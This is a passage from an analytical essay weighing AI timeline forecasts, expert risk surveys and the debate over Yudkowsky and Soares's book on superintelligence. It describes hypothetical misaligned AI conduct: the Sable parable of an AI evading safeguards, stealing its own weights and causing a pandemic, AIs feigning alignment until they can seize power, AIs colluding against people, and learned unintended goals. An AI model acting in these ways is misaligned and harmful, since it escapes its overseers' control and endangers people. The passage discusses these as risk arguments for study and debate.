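Kokotajlo's forecast soon moved close to that date. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. This milestone, which differs slightly from the one in *AI 2027*, is reached once the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Later that year, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

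The median forecast moved by more than a year in three months, so it isn't precise, though a group that publishes its changes is easier to trust than one that doesn't. The original date of March 2027 now looks early. When METR studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even very fast progress in a laboratory would change the world quickly. They distinguish three kinds of progress. Methods are general advances, such as a better language model. Applications are products that use these methods, such as a program that writes and tests software for a customer. Adoption is people's use of those products, and it is slow because people and organizations have to change their habits.

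Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric ones and gained little. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, and only after owners had redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is following the same pattern. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Hospitals and courts are adopting AI even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. A company called Epic released a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, but the tool missed two thirds of cases.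 One signal it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Applications can also be slow to develop where mistakes are harmful. Self-driving cars improved through a loop of practice and correction much like AlphaZero's, but AlphaZero took hours and the cars took over two decades, because engineers couldn't let them crash millions of times. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever AI has to learn something that isn't already in human records. Testing a drug or an economic policy means experimenting on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not let AI developers do that as fast as they like.

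### Doubts about superintelligence as a concept

Like Riemer and Peter, Narayanan and Kapoor object to placing people and machines on a single scale of intelligence. They say the important quality is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have roughly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so a machine would have to outperform people using AI, not just people working alone.

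They accept that chess is an exception, since a grandmaster working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves, but they think few real tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, where they think chance already limits everyone, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They don't count experiments in which an AI persuades people to give a £20 bonus to charity as evidence against the persuasion prediction, because people often donate willingly.

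Comparing AI with people who use AI makes sense for predicting who will hold power, but it can't show that superintelligence is impossible. If a person adds nothing to a machine's work, the team is no better than the machine and keeps up only because it uses the machine. This happened in chess and could happen in AI research. If it happened in nearly every field, AI would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, whether or not intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

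The argument about power is stronger. Even if a machine could design a hundred promising drugs in an afternoon, curing anyone would still require laboratories, patients and regulatory approval. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to limit what AI can do unsupervised, because expensive mistakes are bad for business, and they think more and more human jobs will consist of directing and checking AI. But their analysis excludes military AI, where the pressure to give machines power might be greatest.

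### The reply from the AI Futures Project

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis predictor, but 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Software that can converse and work with ordinary documents needs much less installation than a new kind of motor.

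This is good evidence of fast adoption but weaker evidence of fast change. A doctor who asks a chatbot to review a treatment plan counts as a user even if the hospital runs exactly as before. Both sides could be quoting correct numbers.

The AI Futures Project has a better answer, which is that its scenario requires adoption only by AI companies, the government and the military. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day the model is ready, with no customers to persuade and few regulations to satisfy. The slow spread of electricity through factories is therefore weak evidence about how quickly AI companies would adopt new models.

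The group also disputes the proposed limits on how fast AI can learn. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the group argues that self-driving cars must have needed two decades because AI learns inefficiently from experience, which could improve. To explain what "superintelligence" means, it compares intelligence with size. Nobody can say whether a long thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Even if chance limits forecasting, the group sees no reason for that limit to be exactly at the level of today's best human teams, especially since those teams have improved over the past 40 years.

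The size comparison refutes the claim that superintelligence is meaningless. The driving example is weaker, because a teenager learning to drive already has 16 years of experience of the physical world, and because a drug trial would still take years even if the researcher learned perfectly from every patient.

In much of this dispute, the two sides are forecasting different events. *AI 2027* forecasts what a laboratory will be able to build, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mainly forecast how AI will affect everyone else. They wrote that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". So a superintelligence could exist in a data centre in 2028 while most offices and factories were still working out how to use it in 2035. The two forecasts conflict only if the superintelligence could get around the obstacles to its adoption, for instance by persuading officials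 to remove them, as the AI Futures Project expects.

### What would make the framework fail

Narayanan said in a July 2026 keynote that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one that recursive self-improvement might cause (AI as Normal Technology, *What will be left for us to work on?*).

Narayanan takes the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously but expects less from it than the AI companies do. He treats it as one of four separate kinds of progress, along with humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and says that none of them implies any other. People often assume instead that recursive self-improvement leads automatically to AGI and superintelligence.

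"Recursive self-improvement" can mean very different things. A company could claim it after a model suggested many small changes to its successor's design, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked. Narayanan calls this glorified tuning of settings, which software has done for years. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas now improve AI would be far more significant. He expects near-term recursive self-improvement to bring large gains in things that software can measure, such as speed and efficiency, and much smaller gains in creativity, which nobody knows how to test. The two rejected papers that Kirgis and colleagues reported the same month are consistent with his view.

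Narayanan also agrees, in one sense, that AGI has arrived. He thinks existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without getting any better, as people solve problems of reliability, regulation and training. On that definition, decades might pass between AGI and anything resembling superintelligence. In his measurements, AI agents' accuracy rose dramatically over about two years, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy is useful to a company if it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, but mostly unusable if it fails unpredictably three times in ten at every task.

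However, a discontinuity may be the wrong warning sign to watch for. The AI Futures Project says its model has no discontinuities, only curves that become very steep, which it compares to the face of Mount Everest. If AI research became twice as fast each year, no single month would look like a break with the past, and Narayanan's condition might never clearly be met even as his framework stopped working. A more useful warning sign would be AI doing good research without people when software can't check the results. Narayanan's team is trying to measure this by giving agents problems that human researchers have studied in work not yet published.

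### Surveys that asked about the interval

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. They sent their questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. Respondents first imagined a "high-level machine intelligence" that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then gave the probability that, within two years and within thirty years, it would be followed by machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

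The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. If superintelligence had the same chance of arriving in each year after human-level AI, given that it hadn't already arrived, these answers would imply median intervals of about 13 and 15 years, respectively. The table applies the same assumption to each group.

| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Implied median interval |
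| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People at conferences on AGI | 72 | 15% | 90% | about 9 years |
| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% | 13 to 23 years |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 | 5% | 55% | 26 to 27 years |
| The most-cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% | 27 to 30 years |

The most enthusiastic group supplied the most replies, so the overall figure depends on who was invited and who answered. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the events that the first two groups attended. Only 29% of the most-cited authors replied, compared with 65% of the people at the AGI conferences. Even so, no group thought superintelligence was likely within two years of AGI, and every group gave it at least an even chance within thirty.

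AI Impacts has asked a similar question of people who published at leading machine-learning conferences. In its 2016 survey of 352 people, the median chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" was 10% within two years of human-level AI and 50% within thirty years. The thirty-year median was 60% in the 2022 survey of 738 people. The 2016 wording counted machines that were either vastly more capable than people or vastly cheaper. A machine that did every job as well as people do for a hundredth of the price would therefore have qualified, so the 50% may overstate how likely respondents thought superintelligence was.

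Respondents to the same surveys also judged a version of Good's feedback loop, the argument that once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2022, 54% thought this had at least an even chance of being broadly correct. That is hard to reconcile with a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years, unless many of them expected the acceleration to begin slowly or thought that faster technology wouldn't require superintelligence.

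All these researchers answered before anyone had measured AI speeding up AI research at a leading company. Their answers are a useful record of what informed people thought likely, but an expert on image recognition in 2016 had no special knowledge of what an automated laboratory would do.

### AGI dates depend on the wording

The largest framing effect AI Impacts has published comes from its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast reached 50% in 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. Yet the wording moved the date by 69 years. People may picture a task as a short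 exercise and an occupation as a whole career.

Forecasts have also changed with events. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from AI Impacts' survey the year before, which was conducted before the release of ChatGPT. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people gave dates centuries away.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel used a stricter standard for AGI, which had to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the median date, assuming this happened, was 2050. Among superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, the median date was 2047. On the prediction site Metaculus in July 2026, the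 median dates were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI.

Metaculus forecasters gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this definition makes the forecast easy to score but nearly useless for predicting whether AI will replace professional workers. A vaguer question would be closer to what people want to know, but nobody could agree on whose forecast was right.

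### Probabilities of extinction

Surveyed experts usually put the risk of extinction far below near certainty, but high enough that most people would not board a plane with the same chance of crashing.

| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", if human-level AI is built | 18% (mean) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% (median) |
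| AI Impacts, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% (median) |
| Forecasting tournament, AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Forecasting tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

The two AI Impacts figures are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, and mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Since this effect can double the answer, there is good reason not to treat any of these numbers as a measurement. The result also depends on which average is used. The mean answer to the first question was about 16%, three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

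The 18% from Müller and Bostrom depends on who was surveyed. The mean was 24% among people at the AGI conferences, but 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers. Weighting the four groups equally lowers the overall figure to 14%. It isn't always clear which way selection biases a survey. People who fear AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, but those who consider it very dangerous may be less likely to have chosen a career in it.

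The last two rows come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 to test whether debate would bring people's views closer together. Its 169 participants wrote forecasts, explained them and spent months trying to change each other's minds, with prizes for both persuasion and accuracy. The AI experts' and superforecasters' final estimates of the probability of extinction still differed by a factor of about eight. Unfamiliarity with each other's arguments evidently didn't cause the disagreement.

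### How past forecasts turned out

Experts have been wrong about AI in both directions. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months. At a conference marking its fiftieth anniversary, 41% of voters said machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Müller and Bostrom also report a 2009 survey in which 21 people at an AGI conference gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for human. By 2025, even Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that language models could arguably pass the test.

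The 2022 tournament gives a more recent check, because some of its questions have since been settled. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters, who expected less danger from AI, were further off.

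That result is a reason to give less weight to their 0.38%, but it doesn't show that the right number is higher. Someone can expect a machine to solve olympiad problems much later than it does and still be right that it won't kill everyone. No survey has a record of accuracy on human extinction or on the time between AGI and superintelligence, because neither extinction nor that transition has happened.

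## The book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and its critics

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that human extinction is all but certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, and Soares is its president. MIRI calls extinction "the default outcome" unless governments halt the technology, and its research leaders put the probability above 90% without an aggressive policy response soon. Most surveyed experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction well below one in five.

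The book is about superintelligence and says little about AGI. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal publication Lawfare, Kraus (2025) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the term AGI because people disagree about its meaning, and that they spend little time on dates. They describe superintelligence as "smarter than humanity collectively", a higher bar than Bostrom's. Someone who expects it fifty years after AGI could still accept their whole argument, which requires only that somebody builds it eventually. They think somebody will, because company executives are planning to, AI could automate AI research, and no law of physics forbids it.

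### The argument, step by step

Developers create a language model by running a training algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read those numbers and work out everything the model will do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted", and they first argue that this process produces goals nobody chose. On the book's website, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...* gives the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. The AI might care about red barns, or it might instead like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Each of these preferences produces the same red barn, so the training doesn't favour one over another.

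Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence is human evolution, which "trained" people to reproduce but didn't give most of them a drive to have as many children as possible. Few people, for example, queue to donate to sperm banks. In an online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares asked whether people would pay $1 for a million children to be born with one of their chromosomes each. About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents refused. At $10,000, 30% said they would pay. They equate the offer with having 21,739 children, but the figure should be about 43,000 because a child inherits only 23 chromosomes from each parent. They also warn readers not to take the poll too seriously, since Yudkowsky's followers aren't typical and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

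The second step is that a superintelligence would pursue its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares are describing how it would behave, not claiming that it would have feelings. A chess program protects its queen and lays traps as though it wanted to win, because training rewards whatever wins. Companies are also trying to build agents that keep working towards a result, since these are more useful than programs that only answer questions. The politeness of today's chatbots doesn't reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, who think it comes from a balance among many internal drives and that this balance could shift once a system is smarter or has more control over its surroundings.

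The next step in the argument is that people would be in the way. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, another page on the website, explains that some horses survived the arrival of engines because they were still useful or because somebody loved them. People would likewise need a superintelligence to find them useful or care about them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it wouldn't need people because it could find a more efficient use for the matter and energy in their bodies. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, they say AI is also unlikely to care about people "even a small amount". A superintelligence could therefore kill everyone without hating anyone, much as a builder destroys an anthill.

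Kraus writes that Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose a contest with a superintelligence, which they compare to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. A superintelligence might think thousands of times faster than a person, copy itself in minutes and use science that nobody else has discovered.

The last step in the book's argument is that there is no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to three difficult kinds of engineering. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, a nuclear reaction can run away faster than its operators can respond, and computer security has to withstand an adversary who searches for the one rare flaw. Steven Adler adds in his review that after a failed spacecraft landing, people can try again with a few years' work and hundreds of millions of dollars, but they can't try again if they are dead.

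| Step | How Yudkowsky and Soares support it |
| --- | --- |
| Training produces goals nobody chose | Argument from how training works, and an analogy with evolution |
| A superintelligence pursues them | Argument from what training rewards |
| People are in the way | Argument about efficiency, and an analogy with horses |
| People lose | Argument about speed, copying and unknown science, and a three-chapter story |
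| There is no second attempt | Argument, and comparisons with other kinds of engineering |

The story is about an AI called Sable, which gets round its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls this part of the book a "sci-fi parable" and explains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim events will happen this way. They want to show that the smartest party in a conflict has many ways to win. That is a fair use of a story, but it can show only that a way to win is imaginable, not how likely Sable was to get past each obstacle.

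### Hard, but perhaps not nearly impossible

Kraus accepts that aligning a superintelligence could be very difficult but doubts that the book's analogies show how difficult. Yudkowsky and Soares say superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which can't copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while the predecessors of superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants. Either side can find analogies, but none of them measures the probability of failure.

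His main reason for optimism is that AI could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. The second reply is stronger, because no program can verify that a mind is safe the way the proof checker Lean could verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person fully understood. But people can check some of the work. For example, researchers can train a hidden goal into a small model and see whether a new method finds it. An AI that suggested a hundred such methods would be useful even if nobody trusted it, though a method that works on a small model might still fail on a superintelligence.

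In 2022, three years before the book, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published a long list of gaps in the general argument for AI catastrophe. One gap is that nobody knows how closely an AI's values must match ours. People's values already differ, and most of us don't think the future is lost if somebody else's values shape it. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out a single human value, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but a network trained on many photographs almost never does. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, the errors could be small.

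The comparison works for an AI's knowledge, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about its goals. A system could understand human values perfectly and use that understanding only to pass its training. Grace accepts that if training accidentally produces such a system, its real values could be almost anything.

Developers also may not need a machine whose goals would be safe if it pursued them to the limit, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He thinks the concern about alien motives has "real force", but it worries him less than it does Yudkowsky and Soares, especially for AIs of intermediate ability that could help with safety research. Grace similarly imagines an AI that behaves like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable. It plans and forecasts, but it doesn't look for every way to raise profits, and it never considers taking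 over the world. Its goals might also be short-term. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game has no reason to spend that time gathering resources.

Companies may still push AI to pursue goals longer and more stubbornly, because customers will pay for a system that doesn't give up. Grace replies that employers often prefer a predictable worker to one who advances the company by surprising means. Both pressures are real, and nobody knows which will be stronger in systems much more capable than today's.

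### Could a misaligned superintelligence lose?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the weakest step in the book's argument is the claim that humans would lose to a superintelligence. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that training can't reliably make an AI follow human values. But he finds a tension in their reasoning. They say evolution is too complex for anyone, however clever, to have predicted the peacock's tail, yet their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to crack the secrets of DNA and design new forms of life. If some systems are too complex for any mind to predict, a superintelligence would also have to run experiments, which are slow.

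Yudkowsky and Soares answer, as Kraus reports, that a superintelligence would run simulations, get everything it could out of existing data, build in large safety margins, and use its first experiments to make faster laboratories. Kraus thinks these methods could bring very large speedups but might still not be enough for something like self-replicating microscopic factories, especially if the AI were only moderately superhuman. An attacker also doesn't need to understand all of biology, since natural diseases have killed millions of people without anybody designing them. Lee's objection is therefore stronger against the book's more exotic technology than against the general idea that an AI could do terrible harm.

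He also objects to the book's comparisons with chess. Chess players can see the whole board and start with equal pieces, so a small advantage in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with far less money, territory and equipment than any large government. Brilliant physicists built the atomic bomb, but political leaders kept control of it. Grace adds that the project took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. A Stone Age genius would have struggled to get a pot of water, because most human power comes from knowledge and cooperation built up over many lifetimes.

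This shows that a single machine slightly smarter than a person probably couldn't conquer the world. It is less convincing about a population of them, since AIs can be copied a million times and Enrico Fermi couldn't. Grace accepts that total mental labour matters. She says that AIs that together think slightly better than von Neumann would probably fail, while AIs equal to a million human civilizations would probably succeed. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million artificial researchers at OpenAI suggests that the population could be large from the start, although it would do its owners' work unless something went wrong with many copies at once.

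Lee also suggests that people could use AI to defend themselves. Anyone playing against a chess program can avoid humiliation by running another copy and playing its moves. He therefore asks whether the best AI would become much smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI. He expects rival laboratories to be only a few months apart.

How much protection that gives depends on the speed of progress. If AI made research 25 times as fast, which is the multiplier *AI 2027* gives for a superhuman researcher, a rival three months behind would be missing more than six years of progress at today's pace. The leader might then have weapons or methods of deception that the second-best AI couldn't recognise.

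Yudkowsky and Soares's more basic reply is that nobody would know how to steer the second-best AI either. The machines might cooperate with each other and leave people out. Kraus answers that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion. His point is strongest if the defending systems differ a lot from the attacker. Five laboratories using nearly the same training method could produce five systems that fail in the same way.

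The Sable story also gives its human characters little chance to react. When the story begins, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its developers do no real safety testing and there are no meaningful AI regulations. Kraus called this implausible. Since then, Claude has helped to prove the hypothesis. METR had already studied Anthropic's research, so outsiders had some involvement by the time real AI reached Sable's mathematical level. But Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence from the public, so Kraus's optimism about human vigilance also needs some qualification.

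Grace proposes testing the whole argument by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours, seek power, and can do things no individual can, yet few people expect them to cause extinction. A good reply is that corporations consist of people, who may refuse orders or leak secrets, and who need food and air like everyone else. But the argument then depends on how AI differs from powerful organizations, so showing that AI is powerful and imperfectly aligned isn't enough to establish doom.

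### Weaker systems will come first

Even people who worry a great deal about AI disagree about the last step, and this has led to some of the most careful arguments. Much of the dispute appears in the online discussion of *The Problem*, a shorter statement of MIRI's case. One commenter objected to its claim that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as, or very soon after, it can do the task at all. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman. Someone who had worked on the essay agreed that the line was "decidedly hyperbolic" and proposed saying instead that within a handful of years of AI reaching professional level, people usually can't compete.

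The difference matters because a few years with near-human AI would give people time to study it and use it for safety research. The critic thought three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. This is one person's guess, but it shows how much the fourth and fifth steps depend on the time between AGI and superintelligence.

A defender of the essay denied that a gradual approach solves the problem, comparing it to raising a dragon that will one day be able to burn down your city. You can learn a lot from the dragon while it is small, but at some point you have to rely on those lessons with a dragon that can kill you, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. The defender called this a move from a situation where people can observe failures to one where a failure kills the observer.

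The critic accepted that there is a point at which an AI system becomes able to take over, but not that safety methods which worked before that point will probably fail after it. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though conditions there are different. Anyone who thinks AI is an exception has to explain what changes at that point and why the change would make the safety methods fail.

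The defender replied by imagining two dozen changes. Perhaps twelve have already shown up in weaker systems and clever people foresee another six, which leaves six surprises. A safety method's chance of surviving all 24 depends on how dangerous each change is, which nobody has measured. If the changes are independent and the method has a 90% chance of surviving each one, it has only an 8% chance of surviving them all. At 99.5% for each change, that rises to 89%.

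The most worrying change would be in the AI's own incentives. A system that wants power but is too weak to take it has a reason to behave well, so years of good behaviour wouldn't show that it is safe. The critic agrees that this is the main reason the scenario is frightening. But if people can reliably detect such pretence in weaker models, each generation could provide useful evidence about the next. Kraus adds that Yudkowsky and Soares don't clearly explain why they expect a sharp break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that are too powerful to stop. If the change is gradual, a flaw may cause a serious but survivable disaster before AIs reach that point.

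### Evolution and the number of possible goals

The analogy with evolution supports the idea that training can produce unexpected goals, but it has two weaknesses. Nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, test the system and change the method. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made them care about it directly. A language model has already been trained on millions of descriptions of kindness and honesty before its developers begin training it to be helpful, so those concepts are available to it, even if the later training doesn't turn them into its goals.

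A related argument relies on counting possible goals. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, also on the book's website, says there are "far more scenarios" in which an AI does something else than ones in which it builds a flourishing human civilization. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of the argument, in which a superintelligence could have any of a vast range of goals and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. The conclusion follows only if there is no strong reason to expect training to produce goals in that fraction.

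Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticize a version of the counting argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned so that it can pursue other goals later. According to this argument, training should usually produce a schemer, because a schemer could have many different goals while a system that isn't scheming must have benign ones. Their main objection is that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn.

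For example, suppose a network is given 20 yes-or-no facts about an email and has to decide whether it is spam. There are 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations of facts. If the network trains on 1,000 of them, 2^1,047,576 rules fit every training example perfectly. Nearly all of those rules do no better than a coin toss on the remaining combinations. Yet trained networks often do well on examples they haven't seen, because training strongly favours some rules over others. The number of rules that fit is therefore almost no help in predicting which one a network will learn.

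In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges compares goal-counting to a creationist argument that working proteins can't have evolved because nearly all possible proteins are useless. Gyges argues that both treat selection as a random draw.

This is a strong objection to any argument that relies on numbers alone. But engineers worked for decades to find networks and training methods that generalise well, and a critic of Belrose and Pope can reply that nobody has yet done the same for goals. Good results on familiar kinds of data also don't guarantee good results elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which during training had earned the same reward as going for the coin.

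The coin experiment shows the same kind of error as the red barn example, and this evidence doesn't depend on counting possible goals. Encouragingly, the error became much rarer when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. KataGo's trouble with rings was harder to fix, since new adversaries kept beating it after extra training. The barn example therefore describes something that happens in trained networks, but it doesn't show how often unintended goals will be dangerous or whether developers can find them in time.

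### What would count as evidence against it?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object that Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer a theory that data could refute. Gyges argues in *Against Doom & Pause AI* that two developments should have changed the pessimists' minds. Frontier AI needs enormous amounts of electricity and hardware, so a sudden intelligence explosion can't happen in somebody's basement, as some early scenarios supposed. Language models also understand what people want much better than many expected.

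The first objection is a good reason to worry less about one scenario, though a company with a large data centre could still run a very fast research loop. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply to the second that understanding what people want doesn't make a machine want it too. That reply is reasonable, but it makes it harder to say what an AI could do to ease their worry.

A pessimist who counts an AI's misbehaviour in a test as evidence for doom must also count good behaviour as some evidence against it, even if he suspects that the AI is pretending or still too weak. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is nearly impossible, and that an AI would misbehave in a certain test 80% of the time if it is and 40% of the time if it isn't. Bad behaviour should then raise his estimate from 50% to 67%, and good behaviour should lower it to 25%. Yudkowsky himself has written about this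 rule, which he calls conservation of expected evidence.

Extinction can't be tested in advance, but it would be unfair to reject the thesis for that reason alone. The earlier steps are easier to test. Researchers can check how often training produces goals that developers didn't intend, whether the problem gets worse as models become more capable, and whether a fix that works on one generation works on the next. Clear predictions about those results would answer much of the complaint. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a reply to Barnett and his co-authors, says that disagreement among the pessimists doesn't refute their worry, since the field is young, but is a reason to be "quite wary" of high probabilities.

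### Six steps and some multiplication

In 2021 Carlsmith wrote a report on power-seeking AI for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. He broke the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column of the table shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Carlsmith's claim | Probability | All claims so far |
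| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, very capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it look good enough to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly everybody loses power to them for good | 40% | 5.4% |
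| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to above 10%. Progress in AI since 2021 has made his first two claims look more likely, but even if both were certain, his other figures would give only about 10%. The doomsday conclusion requires alignment to be much harder, or humanity's defeat much more likely, than Carlsmith supposed, and the release of a more capable model doesn't by itself establish either.

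The same multiplication shows how confident a person has to be in each part of a six-step argument.

| Probability of each step | Probability of all six |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 94% |

A person who finds each of the six steps quite convincing, at 80%, should think the conclusion is probably false. To reach 90% overall, each step needs a probability of about 98.3%. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If the six steps were equally likely, that would require more than 99.9% confidence in each.

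Yudkowsky has criticised this way of reasoning, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One problem is that the steps are correlated. Suppose we are equally likely to be in a dangerous world, where AI is very hard to control and each of the six steps has a 99% chance of being true, or a safer one, where each has a 61% chance. Each step then has an 80% probability overall, and multiplying the six together gives 26%. But all six are true about 94% of the time in the dangerous world and 5% of the time in the safer one, so the probability that all six are true is about 50%, almost twice as high.

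Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, because he estimates each probability assuming the earlier claims are true. In practice, people may not adjust enough. Someone who has really imagined a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage should probably be more pessimistic about what comes next than someone who considers the last steps in isolation.

The other problem is that disaster can come by several routes. For instance, people could use a perfectly obedient superintelligence to seize power, or one laboratory might succeed where another fails. If the six-step route has a 26% chance of leading to disaster and two other independent routes each have a 10% chance, the overall chance of disaster is about 40%. Pessimists also point out that survival may require several successes. If ten laboratories each had a 90% chance of building a safe superintelligence, and a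 single failure were fatal, humanity would have only a 35% chance of surviving.

So multiplying probabilities can't establish that the danger is small, and anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Multiplying is still a useful check on certainty. Correlation between the steps and other routes to catastrophe can raise the 26% substantially, but somebody who claims more than 90% has to explain why the steps are nearly certain or the other routes so dangerous. Grace thinks AI catastrophe is a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* similarly calls the basic argument "suggestive but not watertight".

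### The objection about present harms

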